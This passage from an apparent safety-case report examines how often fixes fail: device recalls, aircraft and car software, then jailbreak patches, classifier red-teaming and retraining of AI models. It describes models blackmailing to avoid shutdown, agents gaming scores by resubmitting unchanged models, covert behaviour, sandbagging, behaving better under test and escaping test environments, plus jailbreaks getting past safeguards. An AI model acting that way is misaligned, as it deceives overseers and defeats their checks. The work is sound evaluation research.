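The FDA also uses "effectiveness check" in a narrower sense, to mean checking whether customers received a recall notice and acted on it. Depending on the recall, the company may have to contact every customer, a sample, or none. Such a check can show that a repair has reached hospitals, but not that the repair works. An AI developer that reports a patch as "deployed to 100% of users" has given the same kind of evidence.

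It is mostly the regulator who decides when to allow exceptions to the normal rules. A manufacturer can petition the FDA for an exemption or variance from its quality requirements. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorise a product under a weaker standard than usual, if it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" and the likely benefits outweigh the risks. It can attach conditions to the authorisation or withdraw it. The regulator can therefore permit an unproven measure because it may be better than nothing, but this permission does not count as evidence that the measure works.

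Device manufacturers object most strongly to the cost of testing small changes, especially security updates, where a delay leaves a known weakness open. The FDA has responded mainly by reducing the paperwork. Most routine security patches do not need its advance approval, but the manufacturer must still validate the changed software. Requiring validation but not advance approval would also suit urgent patches to AI safeguards.

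A second complaint concerned warnings and instructions. Under the 2012 European version of ISO 14971, manufacturers were not to attribute any additional risk reduction to information given to users. Manufacturers could fairly reply that clear instructions sometimes prevent injuries. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices counts safety information as a way to control risk, but ranks it below safer design and protective measures such as alarms. A manufacturer that relies on a warning still has to show that users notice, understand and act on it.

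## How often fixes have failed in software, aircraft and cars

The rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants and medical devices cover the possibility that a repair won't work, but they give no failure rates. The best counts of failed fixes come from software, where programmers keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can check whether someone later had to correct a fix.

### Incorrect fixes in operating systems

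*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) sampled fixes for bugs found after release in Linux, FreeBSD, OpenSolaris and a commercial operating system developed over 12 years. At least 14.8% to 24.4% of these fixes were incorrect and affected users. A fix can be incorrect because it leaves some of the bug in place or creates a new one.

The worst results were for concurrency bugs, which appear only when parts of a program run in an unlucky order. Programmers got 39% of those fixes wrong. Such a bug is hard to reproduce, so a programmer can repeat the steps that led to the original failure, see no problem and wrongly conclude that the fix worked. Replay tests of AI models have a similar weakness, because the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next.

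Yin and colleagues found that programmers who had never touched the affected files wrote 27% of the incorrect fixes, and that the reviewers usually lacked knowledge of the code too. These fixes had still gone through the ordinary process for releasing software, so we should expect a fix that nobody has checked to do worse. If 14.8% to 24.4% were the chance that a fix does nothing, the credit formula would cap its risk reduction factor at between about 4 and 7. That is only a rough guide, since an incorrect fix may still remove most of the original problem.

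Capers Jones, a specialist in software measurement, gives a lower figure. In *Geriatric Issues of Aging Software*, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), he estimates that about 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and that the rate rises above 20% in very complex and badly structured programs. His figure doesn't count repairs that merely fail to remove the old defect.

### Attackers who return to a patched flaw

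A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a patch. Each year, Google's security researchers review the zero-days detected in real attacks and check how many resemble a previously known flaw.

| Period | Zero-days caught | Related to an earlier flaw | Share | What counted as related |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | Closely related to a publicly disclosed flaw |
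| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | At least 9 | At least 50% | Variant of a flaw already patched |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% | Variant of a flaw already reported |

The 2020 figures come from *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (Stone, 2021), as reported by WeLiveSecurity (2021). The other two rows come from Stone (2022) and Google (2023). Only the middle row is strictly about patches. Some of the 17 variants in the last row may not reflect a failed fix, because a reported flaw may not have been patched yet.

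According to WeLiveSecurity, Stone found that attackers could get a few exploits working again by changing only a line or two of code. Stone (2020) describes a kind of flaw in Internet Explorer that a Google researcher found in several places in January 2018. The same attackers exploited four variants of it between December 2018 and February 2020.

These shares are all percentages of successful attacks, but someone writing a safety case needs to know how likely a fix is to fail. Suppose software makers patched 2,000 serious flaws in a year and attackers later exploited variants of 17 of them. Fewer than 1% of the patches would have failed in this way, even if variants made up 41% of all the attacks.

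Flaws that attackers had already used are a more informative group to follow. TechTarget reports 69 exploited zero-days for 2021, and seven of the zero-days caught in 2022 were variants of these. That is about one new variant for every ten exploited flaws, within a year or so. An AI developer that patches a jailbreak after real misuse is in a similar position, because it already knows that someone wants to get past its safeguards.

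The counts also depend on how many attacks are found. Google's team caught 58 zero-days in 2021, up from 25 the year before, and Stone told The Hacker News (2022) that the rise was due to better detection and disclosure rather than simply more attacks. Researchers may also recognise a variant of a known flaw more easily than an entirely new attack, which would make the share of variants look too high. People wrote nearly all the fixes behind these figures, so the rates may be different for fixes written by AI.

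### The pilot procedure for the Boeing 737 MAX

Serious aircraft accidents are too rare for this kind of counting, so a regulator that relies on a fix has to estimate how well it will work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made such an estimate after Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty sensor had made flight-control software called MCAS push the nose down repeatedly.

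Boeing began to redesign MCAS. In the meantime, the FAA relied on pilots. On 7 November it issued an emergency directive reminding them of an existing procedure for this kind of malfunction, but the directive did not mention MCAS by name. This interim fix allowed the 737 MAX to keep flying.

The existing evidence was discouraging. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this test. MCAS had also malfunctioned on two Lion Air flights. The first crew recovered, but the crew of flight 610 crashed the next day. Neither crew had seen the directive, so these flights did not test the fix,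 but they gave little reason to expect near-perfect performance from pilots.

In a risk assessment dated 3 December 2018, the FAA nevertheless assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to respond properly, in effect crediting pilots with a risk reduction factor of 100. Even with that credit, the agency projected more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft.

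Accounts differ on whether that projection accounted for the directive. Dow Jones' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019) described it as the risk without the agency's intervention, while the committee read it as the risk with the directive in force but MCAS unrepaired. The committee's reading fits better with a statement by its chairman, Peter DeFazio, who told a hearing that the FAA had assumed 99 in 100 crews could comply with the directive.

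The projection depends almost entirely on that assumption. The table below scales the FAA's 15 crashes to other failure rates and gives a rough chance of at least one crash in the four months after the directive, when an average of about 310 aircraft were in service.

| Crews who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the life of the fleet | Chance of a crash by 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 1% |
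| 1 in 10 | 150 | 10% |
| 1 in 2 | 750 | 42% |

On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after a similar malfunction, killing 157 people. This crash was about 40 times more likely if half of crews would fail to handle such a malfunction than if one in a hundred would. Anyone who had thought both rates plausible should therefore have moved strongly towards the higher one, although one crash cannot establish how often crews would fail.

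The assumption also affected how long the FAA was willing to wait for a permanent repair, which it expected by July 2019. That February, its Seattle office signed a schedule with Boeing based on the risk assessment. If half of all crews would fail, the risk the FAA had accepted for those seven or eight months would have built up in less than a week. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more of the aircraft between the two crashes, so more people were relying on the procedure.

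At the hearing, published as the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Representative Sam Graves put much of the responsibility on Ethiopian Airlines for the pilots it had placed in the cockpit. Better-trained crews might well have done better, but the FAA had counted on the crews of all 59 airlines that flew the 737 MAX. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, defended the risk assessment as one tool among several and pointed out that the agency had acted within days of the first crash. Acting quickly was sensible, but it didn't show that crews could carry out the procedure. According to HSToday, the Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA lacked quantifiable data on how pilots react to abnormal situations.

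The permanent repair was harder than Boeing expected. In November 2018 a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that it would take "maybe six weeks-ish". At the time of the second crash, the company was aiming to finish by 12 April 2019 (Insurance Journal, 2020). Tests of the proposed software then led to more extensive changes, and Boeing submitted a design that used two flight control computers at once, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020). Crediting the first version of the repair would therefore also have been a mistake. The FAA approved the aircraft's return in November 2020, almost two years after the six-week estimate.

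### Tesla's Autopilot recall

A car maker can send a software repair to millions of vehicles within weeks, often before anyone outside the company has tried it. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because drivers were not paying enough attention while using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs constant supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had reviewed 956 crashes, more than half of which had too little data or were not relevant, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall*. Tesla's fix was a software update meant to make the controls and warnings more effective.

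Tesla said in its recall notice that it did not agree with the regulator's findings, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024). The company was therefore designing a fix for a problem whose diagnosis it disputed. That is a reason to want someone else to test the fix, though it does not mean the fix was bad.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its original investigation because of Tesla's Autopilot recall and opened a "recall query" to check whether the remedy worked. It had identified at least 20 crashes involving cars with the update. In its own tests with the camera obscured, it found no difference between the old and new software in when driver warnings began, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

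The camera test is stronger evidence than the 20 crashes because it compared the old and new software directly. It found no improvement, though it covered only one condition. Without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, nobody can tell whether 20 crashes is fewer than there would have been without the update. Even a remedy that halved the risk would leave many crashes in a fleet of 2 million cars.

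Drivers also had to switch on part of the remedy, and they could switch it off again. Fortune (2024) reported that this part included a more pronounced slowdown to alert drivers when Autopilot disengaged. If such a feature halved the relevant risk for drivers who used it, but only one in ten did, the risk across all drivers would fall by about 5%. NHTSA asked Tesla how many drivers had switched it on. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune that he struggled to believe much analysis had gone into the remedy.

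In May 2024 NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) demanded data from Tesla on how well the recall had worked. NHTSA had accepted the recall as grounds to close its first investigation, but it still opened a query to check the remedy. Opening a query does not mean that the regulator found the remedy had failed.

### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating after one of them failed to stop properly for a school bus in Georgia. The school district in Austin, Texas, was recording similar violations with cameras on its buses.

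Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district's lawyer replied that five more violations had followed, one while a student was still in the road (Transport Topics, *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). Some of those taxis may not have had the new software yet. Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says*, 2025) and told the district that day that the problem was fixed. The district recorded its 20th violation of the school year on 1 December.

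The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. A district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025) that Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused". On 5 December Waymo announced a voluntary recall, but said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

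*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* explains that the recall covered software Waymo had released between 20 August and 5 November. The company had already replaced that software, and the recall contained no new repair. The violation on 1 December happened after the replacement. Waymo tested its software with Austin school buses in December, after it had told the district that the problem was fixed. NHTSA asked the company to explain by 20 January whether the recall was sufficient.

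Violations continued into the new year. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) gives a total of 24 by the middle of January, while Education Week (2026) gives 23. Based on the higher total, Austin recorded about 14 violations in the eleven weeks before 5 November and five in the seven weeks after 24 November. The rate fell from 1.3 a week to 0.7, but the later period included Thanksgiving and the winter holiday, and most of the drop disappears when those weeks are removed. The numbers are too small to show whether the update was useful or did almost nothing, and Waymo may have had more taxis on the road by then.

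The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the January violations. On 12 January, a taxi correctly stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without hitting anyone.

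Testing the driving software alone would not have revealed this mistake. To apply the credit formula, Waymo needed to know how much of the risk came from the software and how much from the people supporting it. Similarly, if an AI developer retrains a model but leaves human reviewers to decide the doubtful cases, its re-test has to include the reviewers.

Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, so an unrepaired Waymo was not necessarily worse than the traffic around it. That is a reasonable argument for letting the taxis operate, but it does not show that the update worked. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened its own investigation on 23 January and had not determined a cause when it published these preliminary findings in March 2026. Suspending service for a few hours on school days, as the district requested, would have limited the risk in the meantime.

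### Why these cases cannot give a failure rate

People know about these three fixes because something went wrong afterwards. A failed fix can lead to an 18-month congressional investigation or a regulator's query into a recall, but a fix that works gives little reason for either. Nobody knows how many similar fixes succeeded, so the three failures cannot be used to estimate p, the probability that a fix works.

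Some failed fixes also go unnoticed. Austin could count its violations because its buses had cameras. A city without cameras might have had just as many violations and recorded none. This bias works in the opposite direction, and the cases don't show which bias is larger.

Hindsight also affects which details investigators look for. After a crash, they search the files for ignored warnings, such as the 2012 simulator test, but rarely for similar warnings that no crash followed. The committee's Democratic majority staff, who wrote the House report, also wanted to change how the FAA certifies aircraft. The report's facts about the risk assessment are still useful because the FAA wrote down the 1-in-100 assumption before the second crash.

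Yin and colleagues avoided much of this problem by sampling fixes and then finding out which had failed. An AI developer could do the same by listing each of its fixes on the day it goes in and recording whether it fails in later tests or incidents. After fifty entries, the developer would have a failure rate for its own fixes, calculated from the successes as well as the failures.

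## Experiments on AI models patched after a failure

Controlled experiments avoid the bias in accident records, because researchers choose the failures beforehand, patch them all and report every result. Researchers can also test a patch on the kind of failure that prompted it and on other kinds, to find out how well passing the first test predicts passing the others.

### Patching a classifier from one example

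In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a developer can get from seeing a new jailbreak once. They took one successful example of each of six known jailbreak strategies and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at other harmful requests. They then used these imitations to build five kinds of defence. The best was a retrained classifier that screens requests before they reach the model.

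Averaged over three models, the retrained classifier cut the success rate of attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies on new requests, and by 93.6% when they used unseen variants of those strategies. Peng and colleagues report these as reductions by factors of more than 240 and more than 15. Attacks using unseen variants still succeeded at 6.4% of the original rate, about 16 times the 0.4% that remained for the same strategies.

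Neither figure applies to a completely new strategy, because every attack in the second test was a variant of one of the original six. Suppose one attacker in ten uses a strategy that the patch does not affect, and the other nine use variants. Then 10% + (0.9 × 6.4%) = 15.8% of the risk remains, so the patch reduces risk by a factor of about 6.

Results on familiar attacks also did not reliably predict which defence would work best against variants. A filter that looked for suspicious patterns of text cut the success rate of familiar attacks by a factor of more than 15 after one example, but it lost much more of its effect on variants than the classifier did. Adding the imitations to the classifier's retraining data reduced the share of attacks that succeeded across both tests from 12%, with the original examples alone, to about 1.3%.

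The attacks in this experiment did not change in response to the patch. Published defences have often worked less well once attackers adapted to them. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke many defences within hours of their release.

### Patches that block too much

A patch can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Peng and colleagues found only a small increase in such refusals for their best defence, but they trained and tested it on harmless queries from the same collection.

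Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, looked for this side effect more closely. They studied patches that adjust a model's internal activity as it answers, without retraining it. They first confirmed 50 jailbreak failures in each of several open models. After applying a patch, they retried each original request and 19 altered versions, most with simple changes to wording or spelling. They also tried ten harmless requests that shared the original's structure or alarming words.

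The main experiment tested four methods on four models. The share of harmful requests that a model failed to refuse fell by a factor of 2 to 14, with a median of about 5. This share combines the original request with its variants, so it doesn't separately show the result of replaying the original. The table shows the results for Llama 8B, along with the change in its score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam.

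| Patch on Llama 8B | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Change in exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | none |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | −2.5 points |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | −5.8 points |
| AST | 88.4% | 47.8% | −6.2 points |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | −0.1 points |

After the CAST patch, the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests. Its exam score barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed this side effect. Another model, Gemma 4B, answered only 28% of the harmless requests after being patched with AST, down from 99%.

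These refusals affect safety as well as convenience. A company whose customers complain will probably loosen the patch, and the test results for the stricter version will then no longer apply to the system in use.

### Repeated tests of Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's classifiers that screen requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak against a prototype, and about 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product, so Anthropic had to loosen it.

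One report of an apparent universal jailbreak turned out to stem from an error in the surrounding software, which kept sending a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged an answer. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this error, and testers found it only because they attacked the whole system.

The researchers then trained smaller classifiers with more examples of harmless requests and adjusted the thresholds for blocking. The new version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, 4.4% of attacks got through, about a twentieth of the 86% that got through without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the red team had not targeted the improved classifiers. Its 4,720 hours of testing were on an earlier system that Anthropic did not intend to sell.

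*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test in February 2025 in which Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by its classifiers. The safeguards held for five days against 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total. Over the next two days, four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because an automatic grader gave participants quick feedback and Anthropic did not patch the classifiers during the week. Still, skilled people got past classifiers that had reduced successful attacks by a factor of 20 in automated tests.

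In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report further weaknesses in the original design, which checked requests and answers separately. They replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with its request, then developed versions that used less compute. Paid testers attacked each version. The researchers called a flaw "high-risk" if an attack using it got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions.

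| Version | Testers' queries | High-risk flaws | Flaws per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Cheaper, in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | None by paid testers, some by other experts | 0.036% |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None | 0.050% |

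The first redesign reduced the rate of serious flaws by a factor of 2.1, and the final version by 3.7. These factors are much smaller than Peng's 15 and 240, but Peng and colleagues counted how often prepared attacks succeeded, while Cunningham and colleagues counted how often people discovered a new way past the safeguards.

Even the factor of 3.7 is uncertain. If the final version were no better than the original, its shorter test would still have about a 15% chance of turning up at most one of the 14 flaws found in the two tests. The questions, the rewards and the models behind the classifiers also changed between some rounds. Testers can also miss flaws. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

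### Retraining after a failed alignment test

Developers usually cannot filter out a model's motives, so they retrain the model after it fails an alignment test. Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas where they could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes did. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to correct this.

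Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, which reduced the rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples lowered it to about 1%, a 22-fold reduction. But training on these dilemmas did not reduce misalignment in broader automated audits, so for a safety case about the model's general conduct, the reduction factor was close to 1. The researchers warn that a fix of this kind makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

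The researchers got better results by training the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These conversations looked much less like the failed test, yet a data set about one twenty-eighth the size produced the same improvement, and the model also did better in the broader audit. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%. In a safety case, the description "we retrained the model on ethical advice" would fit both versions.

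Fixes may also wear off as developers continue to train a model. Kutasov and colleagues tested this by training models on documents about Anthropic's principles and then applying reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its behaviour. Encouragingly, the gains lasted, but the later training concentrated on avoiding harm, so the experiment does not show whether they would survive a long period of training on unrelated tasks.

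OpenAI had less success with a similar idea. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training models on documents meant to make them better or worse behaved. The documents had a clear effect in tests that resembled them. In ordinary chat, both kinds of document improved behaviour by about the same amount, and in tests where models acted as agents, neither kind made a detectable difference. The companies used different models, documents and tests, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that a developer cannot assume this kind of training will generalise.

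Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, report the broadest set of results. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten kinds of failure in small open models, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, the agents tried to improve several benchmarks at once. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, with an average of 59%. This average corresponds to a fix effectiveness factor of 0.59, a little below the 0.70 that military planners often assume. It is probably an overestimate, since each figure is the best of many attempts.

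For all ten failures, the leading method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using several different tests while making a fix seems to help it work elsewhere, but the developer then needs another test to evaluate the result. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would last through extensive further training.

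They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and one of these reruns reached the top three for its failure. Littlewood and Wright had warned about this kind of repeated testing of reactor software. An AI developer should therefore report how many times it tested a fix, as well as the final score.

Some fixes hide a failure instead of removing it. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies, including mixing in harmless examples and training the model on good behaviour afterwards. All three appeared to work in standard tests, but when a conversation contained certain cues, the treated models showed the same broad misalignment as untreated ones.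 These cues can be hard to predict, so a developer may not know which ones to test.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes these results harder to interpret. The best-known example is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research. They tried to reduce covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test, by training models to reason about written principles that forbid it.

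Across 26 held-out tests, the rate of covert behaviour fell by a factor of about 30, from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Because these tests differed from the training, they are much stronger evidence than a replay. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behaviour. Schoen and colleagues could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

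Suppose, for illustration, that the retrained o3 recognised 80% of the tests and always behaved well in those. Its overall rate of 0.4% would then mean that it misbehaved in 2% of the others. If it never mistook real use for a test, its expected rate of misbehaviour in real use would also be 2%, and the estimated reduction from retraining would fall from a factor of about 32 to 6.5. This calculation assumes that the 13% measured before retraining was accurate, although the model may have recognised some tests then too.

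*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) provides some direct evidence of such an effect. It describes an Anthropic model that hardly ever misbehaved in tests but often recognised that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved more.

Other evidence suggests the problem may be smaller. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that mentioning a test has little effect on what reasoning models do. It also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A developer therefore can't correct a score just by counting how often the model mentions a test. A model may also be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic chose its main case studies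 in one audit from runs where the model did not mention a test, but said this was far from enough to exclude subtler forms of awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports one case in which the uncertainty was so great that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment. More realistic tests would help, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the most serious risks arise in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

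Developers can at least check whether a fix has made the model more aware that it is being evaluated. When Chen and colleagues had an AI agent retrain an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that increased this evaluation awareness. A safety case could report evaluation awareness before and after each fix. If it has risen along with good behaviour, the fix should earn less credit than its test score alone would justify.

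### How much of a replay result carries over

Only Peng and colleagues tested the same patches on both familiar attacks and close variants in a way that gives a ratio. After patching, about 16 times as many close variants as familiar attacks still worked. A true replay test would probably show a wider gap, because even the familiar attacks used new harmful requests.

The largest data set of dilemmas in Kutasov's experiments gives a ratio of about 22 to 1. That figure means something different because the fix had no measurable benefit in the broader audits, so the ratio equals its success on the original kind of test. With the data that reduced misalignment to 3%, the ratio would have been about 7 to 1.

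For close variants, a safety case author could make a rough estimate by multiplying the risk that remained in the familiar tests by 16. If 1% of familiar attacks still succeed after a patch, the author would assume that 16% of variants do, and credit the patch with reducing risk by a factor of about 6 instead of 100. If 10% of familiar attacks still succeed, the author would give the patch no credit against variants. The multiplier comes from six strategies and one type of patch, so it is a stopgap until someone runs a variant test. It also requires a success rate measured over many attempts, so a developer who has only replayed one prompt and seen one refusal can't use it.

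No similar multiplier is available for new strategies or very different situations. Chen's methods carried over to unfamiliar tests, but Kutasov's first methods did not. In both cases, the researchers had to run those tests to find out.

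## What re-tests found after AI developers announced fixes

In 2026, outsiders tried to defeat the safeguards of several AI products soon after their developers announced fixes. These tests were less tidy than the laboratory experiments, but they involved systems that the public was using or was about to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Reuters reporters, and Mindgard, a British company that looks for weaknesses in AI systems, did most of the testing.

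| Date | Failure | Announced fix | Who tried again | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Grok edited photos of real people into sexualised images | X restricted such editing | Reuters | Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests, and later with 29 of 43 |
| April | GPT-5.5 had a universal jailbreak for hacking requests | OpenAI updated the safeguards several times | AISI | AISI could not verify the final version |
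| June | ChatGPT produced violent and sexual images | OpenAI added safeguards | Mindgard | Mindgard found other ways round |
| July | GPT-5.6 had universal jailbreaks for hacking requests | OpenAI updated the safeguards between rounds of testing | AISI | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round |
| September | OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July | OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra more safety training | AISI | GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models |

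Like the aircraft and car cases, these five can't give a general failure rate.

### Limits on Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, available both on his social network X and separately. In January 2026, it caused an international outcry because users were having it undress women, and some children, in photographs. According to DW, X announced "technological measures" on 14 January to stop the Grok account from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. The measures applied to all users, including paying subscribers. X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal.

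Some governments gave the fix credit straight away. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The British regulator Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. The European Commission promised only to assess the changes carefully.

Nine Reuters reporters then sent Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of the requests, or 82%. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person in the picture was particularly vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 67%. The reporters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all refused every time, so a much better safeguard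 was possible.

Taken at face value, the drop from 82% to 67% is a risk reduction factor of 1.2. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything between the two batches, and xAI did not answer questions about it. If nothing had changed, a drop this large would happen by chance about 8% of the time. Reuters' tests measured how much of the problem remained, but Reuters has no comparable figures from before 14 January to work out how much the limits had removed.

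The limits reduced the number of sexualised images that Grok's public account on X produced. Images in public posts can humiliate someone in front of a large audience, so they may have caused a substantial part of the harm. A safety case could give the fix credit for public posts and little or no credit for private requests.

The fix also did not cover every product offering Grok's image tools, according to AI Forensics, a European non-profit whose findings are reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026). AI Forensics examined 2,000 user conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Grok had a mode for adult content, so this finding doesn't show how many of the images broke the new rules.

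Euronews, which published Desmarais's article, tried one request on 20 January. Grok refused and said that users could no longer "reliably" generate such images. But if Grok was still complying with two-thirds of such requests, it would refuse a single request one time in three. Grok's statement adds no evidence that the fix worked, since a chatbot can describe a safeguard that doesn't work.

### The image flaw in ChatGPT

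Mindgard told OpenAI in May 2026 that a simple request could lead ChatGPT to produce violent and sexual images. According to the security firm Malwarebytes, OpenAI had apparently not replied by the time the BBC took up the story in June. OpenAI then told the BBC that it had added safeguards against this type of request. InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.4 and reports that the researchers found ways around the new restrictions. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) reports that they told the BBC small changes to the request were enough.

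Mindgard had no part in making the fix, and its variant test showed that the fix was incomplete. However, the press accounts don't give the number of variants it tried. The fix was nearly useless if half of them still worked, but it would have stopped most casual users if finding one that worked took 200 attempts. A count would also have been useful because Mindgard makes money by finding such flaws and benefits from the publicity.

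On 14 July, nearly a month after the BBC's report, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the jailbreak also worked on Grok. OpenAI's fix could protect only OpenAI's product. Its safety case may still credit the fix with lowering the risk from ChatGPT, but the number of such images overall will fall by less if people can get them from other products.

### The GPT-5.5 updates that AISI could not check

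OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in April, describes a more serious failure. AISI found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards because of a configuration problem in the version it was given to test. The Decoder's report on AISI's findings gives the same account.

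OpenAI released the model anyway, after its Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks. OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks that other outside testers had found in separate campaigns, and the biology safeguards passed a similar check. These fixes held, at least when the same attacks were replayed. OpenAI did not claim to have blocked AISI's jailbreak, only to have made updates.

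The missing check was probably small, because AISI already had a working jailbreak and retrying it on a correctly configured system should have taken much less than the original six hours. A pass would have counted only as a replay test. But on the published evidence, the updates stayed on the first step of the ladder as an answer to AISI's jailbreak, because the developer had announced them but nobody outside the company had been able to test them against it.

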